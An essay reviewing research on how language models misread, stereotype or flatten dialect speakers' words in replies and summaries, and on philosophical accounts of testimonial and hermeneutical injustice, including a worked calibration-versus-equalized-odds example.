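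The ratings are hard to compare precisely because each variety had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently, and the messages came from different sources, such as personal letters for Indian English and Reddit for standard British English. Still, the people on the receiving end are well placed to judge condescension. A model can understand a message and still talk down to its writer, so a patronising reply isn't a misreading. The same tone might make a firm complaint sound childish when a model restates it for someone else, but Fleisig and colleagues did not test that.

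They also counted distinctive features of each variety in the messages and in GPT-3.5's replies. For standard American English, the replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages, compared with 3% for AAE and 2% for Jamaican English. A model doesn't need to reply in Jamaican English to understand a Jamaican speaker, so this matters less than it might seem to. It would matter a good deal if the model were editing her own words.

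### Whether stronger models close the gap

When both models imitated the style of the message, raters scored GPT-4 10% higher than GPT-3.5 for comprehension, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. Stereotyping increased more for the standard varieties of English than for the others, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because replies to the standard varieties got worse.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compared models on questions with known answers, rewritten in the grammar of several varieties of English. On questions from the exam collection MMLU that each model had answered correctly in standard American English, switching to Indian English lowered accuracy by 18.5 points for Gemma 2B and 9.1 for the larger GPT-4o-mini, though Mistral 7B, a small open model, lost only 8.7. On simpler science questions, GPT-4o-mini lost 1.5 points.

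These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect. A model gets some questions right by luck, so if researchers keep only the questions it answered correctly, its score will tend to fall when they ask them again in any wording.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models with between 14 and 70 billion adjustable numbers. Each model labelled a tweet as positive, negative or neutral in three versions, which were the AAE original, the standard English translation and a translation of that back into AAE. The main measure was

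P(same label for AAE and standard English | same label for both AAE versions)

The condition is meant to exclude tweets whose meaning may have changed in translation. Among the remaining tweets, the label changed with the dialect 13% of the time for Gemma 3 and 48% for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model.

Llama's failures on this test mostly reflect inconsistency, not dialect. Its published rates imply that it gave the two AAE versions of a tweet the same label only about 53% of the time, slightly more often than it gave the AAE and standard English versions the same label (47%). For Gemma, the corresponding figures are roughly 97% and 85%, so dialect made a clearer difference to Gemma's labels. A model that chose labels at random would fail this test two-thirds of the time regardless of dialect, so the results don't show that the largest model was the most prejudiced, or even the worst at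 AAE.

The same study found that models prefer standard English wording even in the middle of an AAE text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The two continuations mean the same thing, so choosing the standard one changes the speaker's voice but not the facts. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference for standard English, and habitual "be" had a weaker effect.

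None of these text studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Comprehension seems to have improved with better models, and the latest ones probably make few of the mistakes ChatGPT made in 2023. Speech recognition gives less reason for optimism, because the gap there has often persisted despite large improvements in overall accuracy.

### Telling the model which dialect it is reading

Sometimes a model misreads a speaker only because it lacks information about where they come from. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives the example of a British customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants in medium. In Britain pants are underwear, but a model that interprets the request as American English would order trousers. This mistake can happen without any stereotype about British people, and it would be less likely if the model had been told that the customer was British.

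Naming the variety is riskier with stigmatised dialects. Fleisig and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-3.5 to imitate the style of a message, raters scored its comprehension 6% lower and its stereotyping 9% higher. One Singaporean rater called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, prompted models to write in AAE and found that the models used it quite differently from native speakers. But a summariser for an HR department only has to understand AAE, not write in it, and a model that imitates a dialect badly may still understand it.

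Naming the dialect in the prompt isn't enough by itself. Deas and colleagues told the GPT models that the text was African American Vernacular English, and the models still misread it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that prompting improved models' handling of AAE less than steering did. Steering means measuring how a model's internal numbers differ between AAE and standard English sentences, then shifting those numbers towards the AAE side while the model runs. It raised the rate at which Microsoft's Phi-4 continued an AAE text in AAE from 39% to 58%, but the model still often used standard English.

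A fairer test for restatements would have a model paraphrase the same AAE accounts with and without being told the dialect's name, then ask AAE speakers which versions were accurate. None of these studies did that. Naming the dialect could make the paraphrases more accurate or less, since Bui and colleagues found that naming a dialect usually made models judge its speakers more harshly than using it did. Explaining the grammar might be safer than naming the dialect. A prompt could state the rule for habitual "be", which is all the model needs to read the employee's complaint correctly.

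## Do summaries drop or replace what minority speakers say?

Even a model that understands every dialect has to leave most of what people say out of a summary. A company that interviews 20 employees about their working conditions may want ten sentences instead of 20 transcripts. Whoever writes the summary selects which experiences the managers hear about. They also choose the words, so an employee's point can reach the managers in a form she wouldn't recognise. Researchers have studied the selection much more than the wording, probably because selection is easier to count.

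### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a speaker's or group's content that survives in a summary. The simplest way to measure it is to trace each statement in the summary back to the people who made it. Suppose that 4 of the 20 employees speak AAE and only 1 of the 10 statements traces to them. They are 20% of the speakers but supply 10% of the statements:

(1/10) / (4/20) = 0.5

The AAE speakers therefore get half their proportional share of the statements. One summary like this proves little, because if each statement came from a randomly chosen employee, the AAE speakers would supply one statement or none about 38% of the time. A shortfall that recurs over hundreds of summaries is much harder to explain by chance.

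Proportional shares can also reward repetition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, imagine a set of reviews in which two-thirds are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative third make four different points. To match the proportions, a summary would have to repeat the positive points. Li and colleagues therefore ask how many accounts support each statement:

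coverage of a group = average of P(account supports statement), taken over all the group's accounts and all the summary's statements

The first measure, Equal Coverage, compares the groups within one summary. If all four AAE speakers made the point in that single statement, their coverage is 4/(4 × 10), or 0.10. If two of the other 16 employees support each of the remaining nine statements, the coverage for those 16 is 18/(16 × 10), or about 0.11. By this measure the summary is nearly fair, although the AAE speakers supplied only one statement. If only one AAE speaker had made the point, the group's coverage would be 0.025. The second measure, Coverage Parity, averages the differences over many summaries to show whether the same group repeatedly gets less coverage.

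Li and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a program that judges whether one text implies another. Anyone who applied the method to dialect would first have to check that the program interprets AAE correctly. If it misread "be messing with my hours", it could report a loss when the summary had kept the meaning, or miss a real loss.

### From tweets to parliamentary debates

Interest in fair summaries is older than today's language models. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) argued that because tweets from different social groups were of similar quality, each group deserved an equal opportunity to have its opinions included in the summary.

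Keswani and Celis (2020), in *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, tested seven programs that summarise a collection by copying out whole tweets. They repeatedly drew 5,000 tweets from a larger set and varied the share written in African-American English (AAE) from 8.7% to 90%. AAE usually made up a smaller share of the 50-tweet summaries than of the collection, even when most of the collection was in AAE. But when the programs summarised tweets containing the word "morning", about 20% of which were in AAE, two of them produced summaries that were at least 40% AAE. Keswani and Celis suggest that the programs scored tweets partly by features such as word frequency, which differ between dialects. Such a program can disadvantage a group without representing anything about its members, but it can't replace their words, because it only copies.

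Most fairness tests of summaries written by language models have looked at political opinion. Li and colleagues tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news, and almost all overrepresented some viewpoints. On all five datasets, sentences copied at random scored as well as or better than every model's newly written summaries on Equal Coverage. But the copied sentences probably scored well because each matches few other documents, so coverage is low for everyone and the gaps are small. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also tested 13 models, on news from outlets with different politics, and found that medium-sized models were often fairer than larger ones.

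*Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) tested whether the input order of tweets from several dialect groups affects the fairness of summaries. The order of speeches matters a good deal when models summarise parliamentary debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech.

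This test was built because the usual scores can miss serious mistakes. In a toy debate, John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste of money. A summary that swapped the two men's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately lowered the swapped version to 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

Most of the models represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate less well, and the two smallest left many of them out entirely. GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce it. Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, most clearly in summaries by the two Claude models. This happened even when the models received the Parliament's official English translations. The models may not be responsible for all of this gap, because the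 translators may have lost some of the content, or the software that compared the texts may work less well in those languages. The smallest models showed no language gap for speeches in the middle of a debate, but only because they represented everyone there so badly.

### Summaries of public deliberation

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, and the researchers trained a small model to predict such ratings. The small model's scores correlated moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, compared with only about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

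For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries were worse at representing those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When software instead picked out the opinions with the most unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Groups drawn at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. The gaps are still modest, as the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by about 0.07.

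A "minority" in this experiment is anyone with an uncommon opinion, whatever their ethnicity or dialect. Leaving out such an opinion doesn't always wrong the person who holds it. For example, one participant uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 opinions can fairly omit that. Other participants only felt that they were in a minority. They often said much the same as everyone else, but less confidently, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the researchers think this made their views easier to overlook. People who lack good words for an experience also tend to describe it haltingly, as Carmita Wood did. If models favour confident statements, their summaries could disadvantage the people Fricker asks hearers to be patient with.

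Models may also favour some kinds of content over others. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that people submitted on American agencies' proposed rules with comments that models generated. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the people's. Claims based on experience almost disappeared, making up 0.8% of the models' claims. *DOCKET* warns that a summariser with the same tendency would tell an agency only "what the median lawyer would have said". But the models were writing new comments, whereas a summariser would have people's experiences to work from.

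*When Models Disagree* (2026) argues that the usual evaluations can't show whether a model reads public comments faithfully. It proposes comparing several models' readings and investigating where they disagree, using 1,260 comments on what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. This could reveal ambiguous comments, but it would miss any loss that the models had in common. For example, it wouldn't detect the change if every model turned "kufungisisa" into "depression".

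### Full coverage with lost meaning

A summary can give a group its full share of statements and still omit much of what its members meant. Suppose two of the ten statements about working conditions trace to the four AAE speakers, which is their proportional share. One of the two is "Some supervisors have changed employees' hours." The speaker whose supervisor keeps messing with her hours counts as covered, because her account supports that statement. But the managers don't learn that the changes happen regularly or that she suspects mischief.

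Vagueness can even improve a coverage score, because a specific account usually implies a general statement and not the other way round. "Employees raised concerns about work" might trace to all 20 employees. A fuller measure would multiply two quantities:

content that reaches the reader = share of accounts covered × share of their meaning kept

Suppose, using invented figures, that a summary covers half of each group's accounts, and that in the parts it covers, it keeps 80% of the meaning for standard English speakers and 40% for African American English (AAE) speakers. The reader then gets 40% of what the first group said and 20% of what the second said, even though the summary covered both groups equally.

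### Summaries of life stories

The most direct evidence on race comes from *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026). The study used interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which 154 Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three small open models summarised every interview five times and listed the person's core values.

The summaries shared about as many words with the interviews across race and gender. Similarity of meaning, which the researchers measured with a separate program, varied more. With Qwen-2.5-7B it was lowest for Black men, and with Llama-3.2-3B it was higher for white men than for Black men or women. Race can't be the whole explanation, because with Llama-3.1-8B white men also scored higher than white women. The program that measured meaning may handle standard English better.

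Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in about a fifth of the summaries of Black people by two of the models, and in none of the summaries of white people. The sample included only four interviewees of each race. The raters found no consistent racial gap in accuracy. One model was more accurate for white people, one was more accurate for Black people, and one was equally accurate for both.

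Some individual mistakes were serious. A Black interviewee described growing up with few good experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". This has the form of Peet's interpretative injustice, since the summary attributes to the speaker a feeling they hadn't expressed. Another summary said that a man's entire life had revolved around addiction, leaving out his early success at school and the family troubles connected with his decline. Models also left out a brother's death and one woman's account of sexual abuse in childhood. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training, which is meant to protect people, may explain the omission of her account.

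The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt giving the interviewee's race and gender. When that sentence identified him as a Black man, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth among his values less often. The interview itself didn't change, so unfamiliar grammar can't explain the difference. A stereotype could explain it, although a stricter test would label the same interview "Black man" and "white man" in turn. Subbiah and colleagues call many of the differences small. They used small models because they couldn't send private interviews to a company's servers, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

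### Culture-specific terms and oral traditions

Nobody seems to have systematically tested whether summaries preserve terms like "kufungisisa", or how models summarise Indigenous testimony. The closest evidence is about translation, where a model also has to find words for a concept its readers may not share.

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested models on passages from novels and found a persistent gap between recognising culture-specific items and translating them correctly. This suggests that a model able to explain kufungisisa might still replace it with "depression".

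Replacement also seems more common than omission. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) examined language models' translations of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Mistranslation was the most frequent error in every model, while omissions were fairly rare. The models clearly tended toward domestication, which means adapting a foreign expression to what readers already know, and this often lost the original imagery. A human translator may have good reason to domesticate a novel, since its readers want to enjoy it, but a doctor reading a patient's history has more need of the unfamiliar detail.

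*From Words to Worlds* (2026) sorts such errors into seven types. In neutralisation, the translation broadly conveys the meaning but makes a specific detail generic, as when neglected burial rites become "a bereavement". In literalisation, each word is translated correctly but the expression's customary meaning is lost. "Thinking too much" would be an example if the doctor was not told that Shona speakers use it as the name of an illness. A clinic that kept only the literal translation would therefore solve only part of the problem.

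There is some evidence on oral traditions, but it comes from stories that models wrote themselves. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) prompted two models for stories in three Indian traditions, including Rajasthani epic and Bengali folk tale. The stories resembled their own tradition more than the other two, so the models had captured something of each. But the stories also resembled one another, with similarity scores of at least 0.65, although the authentic texts were clearly distinct. A model restating a real storyteller's words has much more material to work from and might do better.

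### Writing with people and speaking for them

In two widely discussed experiments, neither of them about summarising, models moved people's expression towards a common pattern. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied the suggestions that appear as someone types. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore.

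The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions changed more than mentions of foods and festivals. They moved Indian writing towards the Americans' natural style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians', though both effects were small.

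One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who wrote with AI suggestions, described lights, sweets and a time of "happiness and warmth". Different people wrote the two texts, so the comparison only illustrates the effect. The second text is true, so a fact-check wouldn't catch the loss of detail.

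Writers can reject these suggestions, but speakers can't reject a summariser's wording, which makes the problem worse. But a summariser starts from a finished account, which may help, since Agarwal and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text supplied an Indian context. If writers adopt phrasing that models suggest, later models will learn from their texts, which is one way the gradual erasure Mollema fears could happen.

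Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied models that generate answers on people's behalf instead of restating what they said. They prompted four models from 2023 to answer questions as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. For some groups, the answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members said. This was especially common for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

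The models also made groups seem more uniform, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When they spoke as non-binary people, they often described the same difficulty, that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants also described using more than one set of pronouns and disputes over who counts as non-binary. Making the models' word choices more random made the text incoherent before the answers became as varied as people's.

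Wang and colleagues connect flattening to epistemic injustice, because others have long spoken for marginalised groups. Flattening is harder to excuse in a summary, which is based on the group's own words. The risk is greatest when the summary reports what a whole group thinks. "AAE speakers were unhappy with their supervisors" could count as full coverage of the group while hiding that one of the four had praised hers.

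### Care records with the gender swapped

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records to test whether models summarise men's and women's needs differently. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, had Llama 3 swap each person's gender, and kept only pairs that matched sentence by sentence in length. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

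Google's Gemma showed many differences between men and women, while Llama 3 showed no significant ones. Gemma used words for physical health about 5% more often for men, and called 167 things "complex" in men's summaries but 105 in women's. In the summaries of one pair of matching records, the man had "a complex medical history" and the woman was "living alone in a town house". In another pair, the man's summary listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

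Both summaries in that last pair include the illness, but only one lets a care manager judge how serious it was, so coverage isn't enough. Rickman also checked whether the models were inventing illnesses for men, but found only 18 invented medical terms in all the summaries, so Gemma was mainly leaving things out for women. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, and the other two were from 2019. The records came from one London borough, and Rickman didn't test whether the differences change the care people receive. The older people's own words had also passed through a social worker before any model summarised them.

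The same design would work for dialect but take more effort. Unlike changing "Mr" to "Mrs", changing "be messing" to "keeps messing" alters a sentence's grammar, so people fluent in both dialects would have to check each pair. Researchers could then count how often the summaries keep details such as frequency, cause and who did what. They would also have to test their measuring tools, as Rickman did when discarding a sentiment-scoring program that gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records. This problem would probably be worse for dialect, since *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that models often label the sentiment of the same tweet differently in AAE and standard English.

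The effect of culture is even harder to test. Rickman removed records that wouldn't make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Applying that rule to culture would remove the Shona patient's account, because there is no English-speaking patient whose distress is kufungisisa. Researchers could instead compare her account with one of similar length from an English-speaking patient who says she has "burnout", another everyday name for distress that overlaps with depression and implies a cause. Shona and English speakers would list in advance what a doctor needs to know from each account. If models kept "burnout" and its cause but replaced kufungisisa with "depression", the need to be brief couldn't explain the difference.

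## When does an error in a restatement count as an injustice?

Suppose researchers ran that comparison and found that models kept "burnout" in 90% of summaries and "kufungisisa" in 40%. The gap would be worth fixing, but it wouldn't be enough to show that anybody had suffered an injustice. Philosophers disagree about what else is required.

### Innocent and prejudiced errors

For Fricker, an error must also involve prejudice to count as an injustice. In one of her examples of a mistake without prejudice, an interviewer doesn't believe an honest but very shy person who seems shifty, because the interviewer relies on a rule that usually works, that shifty people are untrustworthy. Fricker calls this bad luck. *Testimonial Injustice: The Facts of the Matter* (Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez, 2022) changes the case slightly by making the interviewer a white man and the speaker a shy African American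 woman. He may be applying the same rule, or he may be applying it more harshly to her, and he would give the same explanation either way.

Fricker distinguishes systematic injustices, where the prejudice behind them affects many parts of a person's life, from incidental ones. She describes a scientific conference where most delegates thought philosophers of science were out of touch and dismissed what they said. She calls this incidental because the prejudice did not affect the philosophers after they left. She calls injustices that keep happening "persistent", whether or not they are systematic.

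Engineers call any error "systematic" if it recurs in the same direction, so they can correctly report systematic errors with African American English (AAE) without using the word in Fricker's sense. AAE speakers face similar problems in many places, including Philadelphia's courts. But if the common cause is ignorance of their grammar, the problems are widespread without being systematic in Fricker's sense.

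In *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, Perrine argues that many prejudiced credibility deficits don't intrinsically harm the speaker, and suggests that a hearer can harm someone as a knower without any prejudice. If that is right, an error in a restatement could harm the speaker as a knower even if no prejudice was involved.

### Scarce training data, before and after anyone knows

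If a model drops habitual "be" only because its training data included little African American English (AAE), the error is innocent on Fricker's account, and a developer who never thought to test for it is at worst careless.

Now suppose the developer runs the test, finds the problem and doesn't fix it. The next summary is word for word the same as the previous one and does the employee just as much damage, but the developer is now choosing to leave the problem alone. In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, one example of wilful hermeneutical ignorance is designers who refuse to extend their datasets despite evidence that their systems misrepresent people.

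A developer's knowledge of a gap makes prejudice possible but doesn't prove it, because the developer may have a good reason for not collecting more data. The Bengali study *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* avoided gathering social media posts because doing so can expose marginalised people to surveillance.

Better evidence would come from how the company treats similar problems. Suppose its summariser misreads Scottish English and AAE equally often, and the two kinds of error would cost the same to fix. If the company fixes the Scottish English errors within a month but leaves the AAE errors for years, cost is unlikely to explain the delay. If it fixes neither, it may not care about dialects in general.

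On the structural view, when the developer found out matters much less. It affects the developer's responsibility, but employees whose complaints were misdirected before then may have suffered the same injustice as those affected later.

### The Bengali study as a test case

Das, Guha and Semaan infer testimonial injustice directly from a measured gap in their Bengali study. They trained 38 models to score how positive a sentence sounds, combining two base models with 19 datasets, and compared the scores of sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. Twenty-three models gave higher scores to male identities and 9 to female ones. The split was also 23 to 9 between Muslim and Hindu identities, and 19 models favoured Bangladeshis while 10 favoured Indians.

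Their best example is the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment." Bangladeshis usually call water *pani*, while Bengalis in India usually say *jol*. One model scored the sentence 0.98 with *pani* and 0.11 with *jol*, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is in effect a matched-guise test that changes one word, so it shows something about how the model treats a way of speaking, not just mentions of a group.

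It still falls well short of testimonial injustice, because the score measures tone, not credibility. The test also involved no speaker who could be wronged, since its sentences came from encyclopaedias, classic literature, legal documents and the Human Rights Watch website.

The evidence of prejudice is mixed. The split of 23 to 9 suggests that the bias isn't purely accidental. However, some datasets produced a model that favoured women with one base model and men with the other, which is odd if the models had learned a consistent prejudice from Bengali society. Das and colleagues found no significant link between the direction of bias and the dataset developers' own gender, religion or nationality, though they had answers for only 12 of the 19 datasets. The share of models identified as biased on gender also depended on the test, at 85% when comparing numerical scores and 24% when comparing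 the labels "positive" and "negative".

The study is therefore evidence that these models treat some identities and ways of speaking unequally. To establish testimonial injustice, someone would also have to show that a model or its users believed real speakers less because of that treatment, and that prejudice was the reason.

### Proving a single case

Testimonial injustice is difficult to prove even when the hearer is a person. According to Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez, to prove a particular case, one must show that the hearer is prejudiced, that the speaker got less credibility than she deserved, and that the prejudice was the cause. They argue that when the hearer isn't openly prejudiced, nobody can establish any of these with confidence.

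Psychologists have tried to measure hidden prejudice with tests of how quickly people associate, say, Black faces with unpleasant words. But the same person's score varies considerably over days and weeks, and an analysis of 492 studies found no evidence that changing people's scores changed how they behaved. Judging how much credibility a stranger deserves is no easier. In one experiment, 509 people, including police officers, judges and CIA staff, watched videos of people lying or telling the truth, and only the members of the US Secret Service did better than chance at telling which.

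Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez accept that testimonial injustice is common. They think it shows up in patterns, as when employers respond differently to similar applications from Black and white candidates. In their view, we should understand it as a tendency in how a hearer responds to a group.

A tendency is much easier to measure in a model than in a person. If a model has no memory of earlier sessions, a tester can give it the same complaint in different dialects as often as they like, whereas an HR officer who has read the complaint once can't forget it. The test can also use the task that matters, restating the complaint, instead of a reaction time that may have little to do with it.

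Repeated tests can even say something about one summary. In the invented figures used earlier, "claims" appeared in 30 of 100 summaries of the AAE complaint and 10 of 100 summaries of the standard English one. At most 10 of those 30 would have contained the word anyway. So if the employee's own summary says "claims", the probability that it would have used another verb had she written in standard English is at least

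(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 = 2/3

That evidence would satisfy anyone who asks only whether something is more likely than not. Comparable evidence about a human hearer would be hard to get. But the tester needs the same model version and instructions that the employer used, and companies often replace their models.

The calculation shows that her dialect probably made the difference. It can't show whether the model reacted to unfamiliar grammar or to something more like a stereotype, and it doesn't show that she got less credibility than she deserved. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez make this last point about a person who rates women's CVs below equivalent ones from men. The ratings are unequal, but the rater may be giving men too much credit rather than giving women too little. Similarly, a 10% rate of "claims" may be too low for anybody's complaint.

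Critics object that Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez demand scientific proof of something victims recognise every day. The employee probably has access to neither the model nor her own summary, so this objection would be serious if she had to produce the 200 summaries herself, but her employer could produce them in an afternoon.

### Doubting the claim and not the speaker

A hearer can trust a speaker and still reject what she says out of prejudice. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, discusses an example from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Dorian says that Sibyl Vane, the woman he loves, is a genius, and Lord Henry answers that no woman is a genius. Lord Henry rejects the claim because of his prejudice about women, though he has nothing against Dorian as a witness.

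The philosophers Emmalon Davis, Robin Dembroff and Dennis Whitcomb developed the idea of content-based injustice for cases like this. Davis counts it as testimonial injustice, while Dembroff and Whitcomb regard it as another kind of epistemic injustice. Lowe agrees with Davis but thinks the label matters little.

Lowe's argument starts from the fact that belief in testimony depends both on how reliable the speaker seems and on how plausible the story seems by itself. Suppose an HR officer thinks the employee is four times as likely to complain if her supervisor is messing with her hours as if he isn't. If the officer initially thinks this is as likely as not, the odds after hearing her are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the officer trusts her just as much but assumes that supervisors hardly ever do this, and so starts at odds of 1 to 9, the odds end at 4 to 9, or about 31%.

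Lowe also reinterprets the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Fricker thinks the jurors stop trusting Tom Robinson when he says he felt sorry for Mayella Ewell. Lowe thinks they find the story itself unbelievable. Ewell testifies that she offered Robinson a nickel for a chore, while he says he did it for nothing. The nickel has no direct bearing on who attacked her, but it makes her version fit the jurors' belief that a Black man wouldn't help a white woman out of kindness. A juror who had no prejudice about Robinson's honesty, but kept his other beliefs about Black men, would probably still have convicted him.

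The dialect tests described so far would miss this kind of prejudice in a model. If a summariser wrote "claims" for every complaint of racial harassment and "says" for every complaint about the heating, the AAE and standard English versions of each complaint would get the same verb, so the tests would measure no gap. The prejudice could also affect people outside the stigmatised group, such as a white employee who reports that the supervisor keeps changing her Black colleagues' hours. To detect it, a tester would have to keep the speaker the same and vary the complaint.

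The results would be hard to interpret, because some claims deserve more doubt than others. A visitor can check a complaint about the heating with a thermometer, for example. Lowe counts doubt as unjust only when prejudice has distorted the hearer's view of the facts, so the tester would need to know how often each type of complaint is true. Lowe also accepts that small amounts of prejudice about content are everywhere, and that giving someone's word a credence of 0.6 when it deserves 0.65 doesn't significantly wrong them.

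### When fair standards conflict

Anyone who marks testimony on such a scale has to decide whether one person's mark should depend on other people's. Fricker thinks credibility isn't limited, so giving one person more needn't mean giving another less. Lackey (2018) disagrees in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*. If a hearer judges you correctly but overrates all your colleagues, the hearer will believe them over you when you disagree. So fairness may depend on how a hearer rates people relative to each other.

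Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *On the Possibility of Testimonial Justice*, take up this comparative idea and apply a theorem about risk scores such as COMPAS to credibility. They consider two standards that both sound fair:

- **Calibration.** A mark means what it says in each group. Of the accounts marked 0.9, 90% are true.
- **Equalized odds.** True accounts get the same average mark in both groups, and so do false accounts.

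Suppose a calibrated model marks 100 complaints from each of two groups of employees, giving each complaint either 0.9 or 0.4. A full investigation would confirm 80 of the complaints from group A and 60 of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True, marked 0.9 | 72 | 36 |
| True, marked 0.4 | 8 | 24 |
| False, marked 0.9 | 8 | 4 |
| False, marked 0.4 | 12 | 36 |

The marks are accurate for both groups. In each group, 90% of complaints with the high mark are true (72 of 80 in group A and 36 of 40 in group B), as are 40% of those with the low mark (8 of 20 and 24 of 60). But truthful speakers get the high mark more often in group A (72 of 80, or 90%) than in group B (36 of 60, or 60%). Speakers whose complaints are false also get it more often in group A (40%) than in group B (10%). A truthful employee in group B could fairly object that her word counts for less than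 that of an equally truthful colleague in group A.

Better calibration can't remove the difference. Let μ be the share of a group's accounts that are true. For any calibrated set of marks, Stewart and Nielsen show that

1 − (average mark of true accounts) = ((1 − μ) / μ) × (average mark of false accounts)

In group A the averages are 0.85 and 0.60, and 0.15 = 0.25 × 0.60. In group B they are 0.70 and 0.45, and 0.30 ≈ 0.67 × 0.45. Equalized odds would require both averages to be the same in the two groups. Then (1 − μ)/μ would also have to be the same, which is possible only if the groups have equal shares of true accounts. By the theorem, therefore, no marker can meet both standards unless those shares are equal or the marker never makes a mistake.

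Marks on a graded scale can sometimes satisfy both standards if we require only that 0.9 mean the same thing in both groups, even if it doesn't mean 90%. Binary marks of "credible" or "not credible" still can't, except in the special cases already mentioned or when the marker is wrong every time. A summariser's choice between "says" and "claims" would be a binary mark if readers took it as a verdict on credibility.

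The theorem doesn't show that speakers of one dialect tell the truth less often than speakers of another, or explain where figures like 80 and 60 come from. If investigators dismiss group B's complaints too quickly, the company's records will make the group look less truthful than it is. The theorem also can't justify a gap in a matched-guise test, where every account appears in both dialects and the shares of true accounts are therefore equal. And it applies to credibility scores, not to a summary that turns "be messing" into "is changing".

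Fricker would add that nobody in the example is prejudiced. Stewart and Nielsen reply that a distribution of credibility can be unfair even when no one's bias caused it, as many people think a distribution of income can be. But their main conclusion, that testimonial injustice is inevitable in a wide range of situations, is hard to accept, because a hearer can hardly owe speakers something arithmetically impossible.

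It seems more sensible to choose between the standards according to the task. Stewart and Nielsen mention a distinction from psychological testing that could help. A test that measures something should be as accurate as possible, while a test that decides a contest should be as fair as possible, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. A doctor who uses a patient's account to choose a treatment is measuring, whereas an HR department that can investigate only ten complaints a month is deciding a contest among the people who complain.

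### A proposal for measuring epistemic unfairness

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, looks beyond group averages. It defines an epistemic deficit as

Δ = | I* − I |

where I* is the ideal condition and I is the actual one. For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable the speaker is and I is how much credibility the hearer gives her. For hermeneutical injustice, I* is the interpretive resources available in principle and I is those a person can actually use. Quaresmini and colleagues then borrow indices from economics, such as the Gini index of income inequality, to describe how unevenly credibility or other epistemic goods are spread among people.

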